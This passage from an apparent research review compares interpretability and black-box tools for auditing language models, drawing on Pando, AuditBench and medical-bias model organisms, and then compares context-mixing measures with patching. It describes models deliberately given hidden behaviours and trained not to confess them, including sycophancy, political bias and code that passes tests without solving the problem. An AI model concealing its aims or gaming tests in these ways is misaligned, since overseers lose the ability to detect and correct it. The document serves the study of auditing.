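Pando suits token scores, so these results don't show that token scores help auditors more than circuits do in general. Everything that determines a decision in Pando is in ten labelled fields in the prompt. The auditor's main problem is to find out which fields matter, and token scores measure that. The model organism trained to exploit reward models had an aim that did not correspond to any word in the prompt, and a test like Pando cannot show which tool would have found it.

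GPT-5.1 also received the tools' output in very different forms. RelP and gradients gave it a score for each token and each field, with a note that high-scoring fields were more likely to be in the rule. Circuit tracing gave it a list of features and connections, which the researchers had filtered and cut to about 200,000 tokens. The comparison therefore depends on both the information each tool provides and how easily a language model can read its format.

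Circuit tracing had the further problem that its transcoders came from the original Gemma model, whereas fine-tuning had changed the attention heads' query and value matrices. The unchanged MLPs therefore received inputs that the transcoders had not learned to handle. Circuit tracing also takes the attention weights as given, so it would miss any part of the rule that worked by redirecting attention. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning to keep the models closer to the original, but this did not help the other white-box tools. They did not report whether it helped circuit tracing.

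The auditor in Zhong and colleagues' study could not choose her own inputs either. In practice, an auditor who can compute a model's gradients can also run it as often as she likes, so she could change one field at a time and see how the answer changes. Zhong and colleagues established which fields actually mattered in much the same way, by redrawing each field's value 10,000 times. Limiting the auditor to ten random examples isolates what a tool adds, but it also rules out the simple experiments she would normally try first.

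Even within that limit, better reasoning about the examples could replace much of what RelP added. A program with no access to the model's internals generated 200,000 random trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote. It reached 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on those with misleading ones, compared with 79.7% and 78.7% for RelP. This closed nearly half of the gap between the unaided GPT-5.1 and RelP in the first case and almost all of it in the second, although the program had an unfair advantage because it was built on the fact that the rules were trees.

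These objections still leave a narrower finding, that gradient-based token scores carry information about which parts of an input drive a decision. It is uncertain whether this holds for much larger models. In tests by Jafari and colleagues, RelP's scores for components matched the results of actual patching least well in the largest model.

### Finding a behaviour nobody has described

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game set a harder task. Four human teams investigated the reward-model exploiter without knowing its aim, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them identified the aim. Four attempts are too few to show which tools led to success, and the teams could not repeat the game once they knew the answer.

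Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, had an AI agent play the same game. The agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the model's training data. It found the aim in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The paper concludes that the interpretability tools and the training data search were both key to winning.

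In one published example, interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. White-box tools seem most useful here as a source of guesses that the auditor can check by ordinary means. This evidence is limited because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, and an outside auditor may not have the training data to search.

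Sheshadri and colleagues extended the game to 56 models, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to adopt one of 14 behaviours. These included deferring to users who are wrong, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half the models learned from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described the behaviour, with 40,000 documents per behaviour. Many models readily confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. The milder method taught them to imitate evasive replies, and the tougher one also penalised confessions.

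Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator. It examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and a run succeeded if any of Haiku's ten final guesses described the behaviour. Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of runs with plain chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which didn't need access to the model's internals. With this tool, a second language model wrote many beginnings of texts, the examined model continued them outside the chat format, and the second model collected the results. In similar set-ups, Haiku succeeded in 53.2% of runs when the examined model wrote the user's messages, and in 51.6% when the first words of its replies were forced. When Haiku had to write the prompts itself, the three techniques did no better than plain chat.

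The best tool succeeded in 58.0% of runs on average, but its success rate varied widely between models. It was 83–87% on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, which implies only about 31% on the rest. A model trained this way may reproduce those documents when it has to continue a text, so part of the tool's success probably comes from recovering the training data. That would not work on a model that learned its behaviour another way.

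The white-box tools were two kinds of steering vector, autoencoder features, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. These tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference on the conversation-trained models with the same milder training. With the tougher training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Overall, steering models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

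Individual cases varied just as much. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when users brought up particular laws, and plain chat revealed this in only 1 of 16 runs. Autoencoder features about governance prompted Haiku to ask about AI policy, and it found the behaviour in 8 runs. It did so in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with the text-completion tool. No white-box tool helped with the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers. But when these models had to write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and Haiku found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder training.

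### When good evidence does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can produce useful evidence without making the investigator more successful. Sometimes Haiku didn't use the tool at all, as in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion.

Other tools misled Haiku. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and Haiku then spent its time on those. Haiku also relied too heavily on summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that holds long test conversations with a model. With these summaries, Haiku questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

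In other cases the clue was available, but Haiku could not turn it into a hypothesis. One model responded to impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive-programming problems, but Haiku kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Haiku 4.5 is a weak model by current standards, and a more capable investigator might have made the connection, so the gap may narrow as agents improve.

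Tool design also matters. Apart from steering, the white-box tools in AuditBench used 50 generic prompts, so Haiku could not run them on a suspicious conversation. This is a serious disadvantage for behaviours that appear only in particular situations. The best black-box tools let Haiku suggest what the prompt-writing model should try.

None of AuditBench's 13 sets of tools included token attribution or circuit tracing, so its results don't test Pando's ranking of those two methods. The only white-box tools in both benchmarks are the logit lens and autoencoder features, which helped little in either.

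### How the test models were made

Both benchmarks use models that researchers altered on purpose, and how they did so can affect the results. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that Pando's fine-tuning had damaged the models. On a test of general conversation, the 80 car models without explanations scored about 86% as high as the original Gemma model. Their written reasoning on maths problems was also easy to tell from the original's.

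Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The conversation score rose to about 94% of the original, and the reasoning became much harder to tell apart. They then reran nine of Pando's tools and baselines five times on both versions of each model. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Four measures of how closely a model resembled the original explained 25% of the variation in improvement for the logit lens and 16% for circuit tracing, though leaving out a single model could make the circuit-tracing link statistically insignificant. They found no link for gradients.

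These are correlations across models, so they do not show that retraining would change Pando's ranking. They do give some reason to think that damage to the test models affected some tools more than others.

The reruns also showed that a single audit can be unreliable. An auditor with RelP scores investigated the same model five times. The model's true rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower. The auditor's rule relied mainly on interior and price in three runs, on interior and two irrelevant fields in one, and on fuel economy alone in another. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Averaging over 240 models reduces this noise, but a real auditor usually has one model to judge and would have to repeat the analysis.

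Some of Pando's rules are also simpler than they look. When both branches at a point in a tree lead to the same answer, the field tested there has no effect. For 10 of the 20 two-field car rules, a one-field rule gives the same answers on all 100 inputs.

Wang and colleagues then built models with a more realistic flaw by training Llama-3.1-8B to give biased answers to medical questions. Some versions favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated the 163 models that had learned their bias. It started from ten sample answers and could use honesty steering, autoencoder features or the Jacobian lens, a method related to the logit lens. A judge scored each of its conclusions from 1 to 5.

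Without white-box tools, the auditor did best on race and worst on age, largely because of how often each bias showed in the models' written reasoning. Among the biased answers, the models openly relied on the patient's race in 79% of cases, on sex in 44% and on age in 9%. All three white-box tools helped with the race bias, which was already the easiest to find. The auditor most needed evidence beyond the written reasoning for the age bias, but there the tools tended to hinder the auditor, and steering lowered the average score by 0.21 points.

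Steering misled the auditor of one model with the age bias. A sample question mentioned a patient taking valproic acid, but the steered reply invented treatment with lithium. The auditor then suspected a link between bipolar disorder and lithium, spent an entire run on it, and did not test age in any run. The auditor's average score fell from 3.11 to 1.00. The Jacobian lens was more useful with a model that gave Asian patients low doses. It showed words such as "ethnicity", "dosage" and "minimal", which helped the auditor identify underdosing and raised its score from 3.44 to 4.44.

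Making test models more realistic can make them easier or harder to audit. Race-biased models that kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more of the bias in their reasoning and through the Jacobian lens, but gender-biased models that kept more of their conversational ability revealed less through the lens. Researchers therefore cannot simply correct a benchmark's results for the damage training does to the models.

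A 2026 experiment by Anthropic gives another reason not to rely too much on success with altered models. AI agents tried to predict a model's behaviour using three interpretability tools, each of which had helped in earlier auditing games on fine-tuned models. None of the tools did better than reading the transcript alone, across two target models and three families of predicting agent. The agents sometimes used the tools' output, and in one case a readout helped an agent work out the cause of an error.

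### Which method for which task

Token scores have the best record in predicting decisions when the relevant information is in the prompt and the model's own account is missing or false. Nobody used them to search for a hidden behaviour in AuditBench or the medical audits. They can be expected to help less there, because a token score explains a reply the auditor already has. With the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers, the hard part was finding a conversation in which the behaviour appeared. Once Haiku had such a conversation, token scores might have shown that the user's employer mattered, but changing the employer and asking again would also have shown this.

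Circuit tracing's last place in Pando is weaker evidence against the method than it suggests, because the models were altered and the format was unwieldy. The evidence for circuit tracing is also limited, because Lindsey and colleagues already knew what to look for when they found features for the exploiter's aim. The 2025 game used the same kind of model, so researchers could test the method properly by giving feature graphs to an auditor who does not know the aim. Patching is also untested as a way to discover hidden behaviour, because neither benchmark let the auditor patch components. It would probably be most useful later in an audit, because the auditor must have seen a behaviour before she can choose prompts that differ in the right respect.

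Varied prompting has the best average results for finding hidden behaviour, so it is a sensible place to start. An auditor with white-box access can then use activation oracles or learned features to suggest further ideas, as long as she tests each one on the model before building on it. Any method is likely to do less well on models that learned their behaviour from examples and were trained hard not to confess it. On these models in AuditBench, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Finding nothing in such a model is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

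## What context-mixing scores add once components can be patched

Value zeroing is itself an intervention on a component. A token's value vectors are activations, and setting them to zero changes the model's computation just as overwriting an attention head's output does. *MIB* counts setting activations to zero as a kind of activation patching. Value zeroing differs from other patching mainly in where the researcher measures the effect, so an auditor who can already patch components has to ask what she gains by measuring it at the output of one layer.

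### Three ways to cut off a token

Value patching replaces a token's value vectors in one layer with those from an altered version of the text, then runs the rest of the model. Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). It leaves the value vectors unchanged and stops one position from attending to chosen tokens.

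| | Value zeroing | Value patching | Attention knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One token's value vectors in one layer | One token's value vectors in one layer | The attention links between chosen positions, over several layers |
| What replaces it | Zeros | Values from an altered text | Nothing, since the links are blocked |
| Where the effect is read | Another token's vector at the layer's output | The probability of the answer | The probability of the answer |
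| Contrast prompt needed | No | Yes | No |

Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position of a factual prompt to the words naming its subject, over windows of nine layers in a GPT-2 model and five in GPT-J. Doing so in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the prediction by up to 60%. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) applies the method to factual questions in several languages, with windows based on six layers. Information about the subject and the requested attribute reached the last position mainly in layers 10 to 20, in English and other languages.

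If a researcher knocks out a link before the softmax, the remaining attention weights rise, as they do when a token is missing from the prompt. Value zeroing avoids this complication.

The ranking of two tokens can reverse depending on whether their effect is measured on a vector inside the model or on the output logits. Suppose a model predicts "his" or "her" from a vector that is the sum of (3, 0) from "theater" and (0, 1) from "actor". Let the logit difference in favour of "his" be twice the second entry, so it starts at 2. Zeroing "theater" changes the vector from (3, 1) to (0, 1), a cosine distance of 0.68. Zeroing "actor" changes it to (3, 0), a distance of 0.05. Value zeroing therefore scores "theater" about 13 times as high, although only "actor" affects the pronoun. If the contrast prompt replaces "actor" with "actress", patching in the values from "actress" gives (3, -1), and the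 logit difference falls to -2. Patching "theater" has no effect because it is the same in both prompts.

Both results are correct. "Theater" supplies most of the vector, and it might determine some later word. But an auditor who wants to know what determined the pronoun needs to measure the effect on the output.

She could also combine features of these methods, for example by setting value vectors to zero and reading the logits. This would need no contrast prompt. But zeroing can put a model in a state that no real text produces, and Geng and colleagues found it unreliable for judging circuits.

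### The same cues, measured both ways

The most direct comparison comes from *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024), which tested BERT and GPT-2 on short Wikipedia biographies. Each biography indicates a person's gender several times through names, pronouns and words like "actress", and the models had to supply the last pronoun. Any one of these cues could in principle determine the pronoun, so the experiment shows which ones a model relies on when several are available.

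The test set had 287 biographies for each number of cues from two to six. The researchers kept only cases where the model got the pronoun right and tested each model before and after fine-tuning on the task. Fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy from 86.6% to 97.8% and GPT-2's from 66.7% to 77.9%.

Measured by value zeroing, BERT drew most on the earliest cues from its middle layers onwards, and fine-tuning concentrated this reliance on the first. GPT-2 drew mostly on the later cues, with the strongest effect near its last layers. The first cue was usually the person's first name, so the researchers also replaced it with "he" or "she" and removed the surname. The pattern stayed the same, which suggests that the cue's position mattered more than whether it was a name.

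For value patching, they wrote a version of each biography with the opposite gender. "Ron Masak is an American actor" became "Amy Willinsky is an American actress", with names chosen to have the same number of tokens. They then replaced one token's value vectors at a time, layer by layer, and measured the fall in the probability of the correct pronoun:

$$p_t - p_t^{\neg j}$$

Here $p_t$ is the original probability and $p_t^{\neg j}$ is the probability after patching token $j$. Early cues again dominated in BERT and later ones in GPT-2.

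The one exception was biographies with only two cues, the first name and the surname. Patching the first name affected GPT-2's answer more than patching the surname, but value zeroing still gave more weight to the surname. Patching gives the more sensible result here, because a surname indicates little about gender unless the model has memorised the person. As in the "theater" example, the likely explanation is that zeroing removes everything the surname contributes, while patching mainly changes what it carries about gender.

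Other context-mixing scores did less well. Raw attention and rollout showed no clear pattern in either model. Kobayashi and colleagues' norms agreed with value zeroing in BERT, but Amirzadeh and colleagues had no version of them for GPT-2.

### Confirmation or redundancy

Proponents of context mixing can take this as confirmation. Value zeroing used no information about the correct pronoun or the opposite gender, yet it usually identified the cues that affected the answer. That gives some reason to trust it when no suitable contrast prompt exists.

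Someone who favours patching can reply that the auditor learned the same thing from patching, along with how it affects the answer, and that she should trust the patching results where the two methods disagree. Once she has those results, the value-zeroing scores add little.

The experiment can't show which of these views is right, because it covers only a case in which both methods work. Value zeroing would be most useful where patching is impractical, but the agreement is untested there. The two methods are also not fully independent, because both change the value vectors and differ only in what replaces them and what is measured. Amirzadeh and colleagues chose to patch value vectors because this leaves the attention pattern in the patched layer intact, as value zeroing does. The comparison also uses averages over many biographies, which may not hold for a single text. In one example, GPT-2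 used the first cue as well as the last.

### Tracing routes through heads and MLPs

Most context-mixing scores show how tokens influence one another, but not which attention heads or MLPs are involved. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) extends ALTI to identify these components. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the token vectors at each stage of each layer. The edges are the attention heads, MLPs and residual connections that carry information between these vectors.

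The procedure works backwards from the vector that produces the prediction:

1. Split the vector into everything that was added to form it, with one part for the MLP, one for the residual connection and one for each head's contribution from each token.
2. Score each part by how close it is to the total, using ALTI's distance measure, so that the scores add up to 1.
3. Keep the edges whose score is above a threshold, such as 0.04.
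4. Repeat from the nodes at the other end of those edges until the routes reach the prompt.

If three parts have shares of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, a threshold of 0.04 removes the third part and everything that reached the node only through it. The method needs one forward pass and no contrast prompt. It took 5 seconds on 50 name-task sentences, compared with a published figure of 8 minutes for ACDC.

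In GPT-2 small, the routes included most of the heads that patching had found for the name task, along with general-purpose heads such as those that attend to the previous token. The general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. The method finds whatever contributes to a prediction, and subtracting a contrast brings it closer to finding what is specific to the task.

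They also argue that patching depends too much on the chosen contrast. Earlier work on the task of completing a later year used a starting year ending in "01" as the contrast. The routes hardly changed with that choice, because the model still has to pick a larger number. With "00", the heads known for comparing numbers became less important. This is a fair warning about contrast prompts, but dropping the contrast doesn't remove the problem. It broadens the question, and the auditor then has to separate the general-purpose heads from the rest.

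Asking the broader question can still reveal patterns that nobody had to guess in advance and write prompts to find. When Ferrando and Voita examined Llama 2-7B on 1,000 ordinary sentences, a group of 826 tokens stood out, 823 of which were the first full stop in a text. In most layers, attention and the MLPs added almost nothing to these tokens, and for later tokens they acted like the marker that begins a text. The researchers also found heads that mattered for addition but were among the least important on general text.

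### Information flow routes in MIB

The MIB benchmark tested the routes against attribution patching in 2025. Its circuit track uses four kinds of task: choosing the right name, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each method scores the model's connections, and the benchmark keeps the best-scoring ones at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. Everything else gets its activation from a matching prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference, $C_k$ the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every connection replaced, the faithfulness of the circuit is

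$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Two summaries cover all sizes at once:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR rewards circuits that favour the right answer, and higher is better. CMD measures how far circuits depart from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best. Random scores get a CMD of about 0.75, because a random circuit typically does nothing useful until it contains half the model. These were some of the CMD results:

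| Task and model | Random | Information flow routes | Attribution patching | Attribution patching with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Colours, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Harder science, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
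| Average of all 11 combinations | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The routes beat random scores in 9 of the 11 combinations, but by no more than 0.03 in any of the three that used Gemma. Their score for Qwen on the name task improved from 0.62 to 0.24 on a second, private set of test prompts, so individual results may not be stable.

The benchmark favours methods that use the matching prompts, because it also uses those prompts to judge the circuits. Another version of attribution patching shows roughly how much this matters, because it replaces activations with averages and so needs no matching prompts. Its average CMD was 0.19, which is worse than 0.08 but still much better than 0.56. It still had one advantage over the routes, because its gradients start from the two candidate answers, while the routes don't depend on which answers the auditor wants to compare. On CPR, it scored 0.47 and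 the routes scored 0.46.

MIB also includes a small transformer that its developers trained to solve the name task with a known circuit, so they could check directly whether each method ranked the true connections above the others. The routes scored 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attribution patching scored 0.73, or 0.71 to 0.81 with integrated gradients. Actually patching every connection scored only 0.28, perhaps because the researchers ran it on fewer examples. The routes were competitive on the one model with a known answer, but that model has just six layers and does one task.

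These results also provide little evidence about the token maps. MIB's circuits connect components without distinguishing token positions, so showing which token passed information to which doesn't improve a method's score.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. None was a context-mixing method, although Mohebbi, who developed value zeroing, was one of the organisers. One team improved its results by averaging the scores of several methods, combining versions of attribution patching with a method that learns which connections to remove. Another improved its results by discarding connections whose effects changed sign between samples. Adding a context-mixing score to such an average would be an easy way to test whether the score contains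 information that the other methods miss.

In 2026, Zhang and Wang found that their five-step correction to attribution patching beat both the plain and the integrated-gradients versions in five of six MIB settings. Matryoshka attribution then scored highest on CPR, though Arora and colleagues did not rerun information flow routes for comparison. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which presents a competing method, traces most of Matryoshka's lead to circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. CMD is therefore the safer measure for an auditor who wants to explain a model's actual behaviour.

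### Where an auditor might still want a map

Patching needs a question with a measurable answer. For the balloon refusal, the auditor can compare "I'm sorry" with "Blowing up a balloon". If a model writes a long report that subtly favours one side, she may not know which tokens to compare, or how to write a prompt that differs only in the right respect. She can still use a context-mixing score to see which parts of the prompt each sentence drew on.

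The map also shows connections that ordinary patching doesn't. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides to cite a document. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant document or an unrelated one, and patched activations between the two runs. They measured the logit difference between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop.

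The question's wording was identical in both runs, yet patching the activation at "Uganda" in the question could restore or prevent the citation. That activation seemed to encode that the word also appeared in the document. Changing one middle-layer head removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite. Van Dort and Heuss suspect that the model cites partly because names match, whether or not it used the document to find the answer. This matters to auditors because users trust citations.

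They acknowledge that their patches identify important places in the model but not the directed links between them. Finding those links would require path patching. A context-mixing map of the second "Uganda" would show at once whether information from the first one reached it, and in which layers. The auditor could then patch only the links in the map.

Narrowing down which token pairs to patch would help most with long prompts. A 1,000-token prompt has about 500,000 pairs in which the later token can draw on the earlier one, so testing each pair separately in every layer of a 32-layer model would take about 16 million patches. Context-mixing scores from a single forward pass could reduce these to a short list. AttnTrace already does something similar with plain attention.

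### What the maps leave out

Value zeroing and information flow routes both hold attention weights fixed, so neither can explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. In GPT-2's name task, a map could show the final "to" drawing on the second "John" in the middle layers and on "Mary" later. The map would not show that the first step directs the second, which Wang and colleagues found by patching.

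Information can also enter a vector without affecting anything the auditor cares about, as "theater" did. Amirzadeh and colleagues added value patching because a score read from a representation can't show whether the model uses the information in it.

Whether value zeroing saves computation depends on which patching method the auditor compares it with. For a 100-token prompt and a 12-layer model, value zeroing takes about as much computation as 100 forward passes and produces a context-mixing map for every layer. Patching each token's values in each layer takes 1,200 runs, but each run can start at the patched layer, so the total is about 650 full passes. Attribution patching with zero as the baseline can estimate all these patching effects from one forward and one backward pass, with no contrast prompt. The estimates can be wrong, but they are estimates of effects on the output. Value zeroing's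 remaining advantage is that the auditor doesn't have to choose an output to measure.

Most of the evidence also comes from small models. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tests value zeroing on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which read text in both directions, and the cue study adds GPT-2. Results on larger chat models are mixed. Value zeroing did well in some of Huang and Chan's tests, while rollout and information flow routes did badly in tests by Jantsch and colleagues.

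### From translation errors to a proper trial

AuditBench and the medical audits gave their investigators no context-mixing scores, and the agent that searched for a better Pando auditor tried attention weights and discarded them. The nearest practical use is still detecting invented content in translations, a task with a clear outcome but only a modest argument for the method. Dale and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that Ferrando and Voita cite, found that the model's internal workings alone do well at this task and that sentence similarity does even better.

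The citation problem would make a good trial. Researchers could train half the copies of a chat model to cite a document only when it contains the answer, and the other half to cite a document whenever it mentions the person or place in the question. Both kinds would behave alike on ordinary prompts. An AI auditor would investigate each copy and predict whether it would cite documents that name the right place but lack the answer.

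Four auditors with equal computing budgets would examine each copy. The first could only vary the prompts. The second could also patch components and run attribution patching. The third would have all these tools plus context-mixing maps, and the fourth would have the same tools but with maps from an unrelated prompt. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether any gain came from the information in the maps or just from having more material to think about. Each audit would need to be repeated, because single audits proved unreliable in Pando.

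The researchers should run the trial on short questions, where a contrast prompt is easy to write, and on long documents, where it isn't. They should count each auditor's correct predictions and the patches she needed. If the genuine maps improved neither measure, an auditor with patching tools could do without them. If they helped only with long documents, she should use them there to choose what to patch. A clear gain on short questions as well would mean the maps contain information patching misses, and would justify testing them on hidden behaviours like those in AuditBench.
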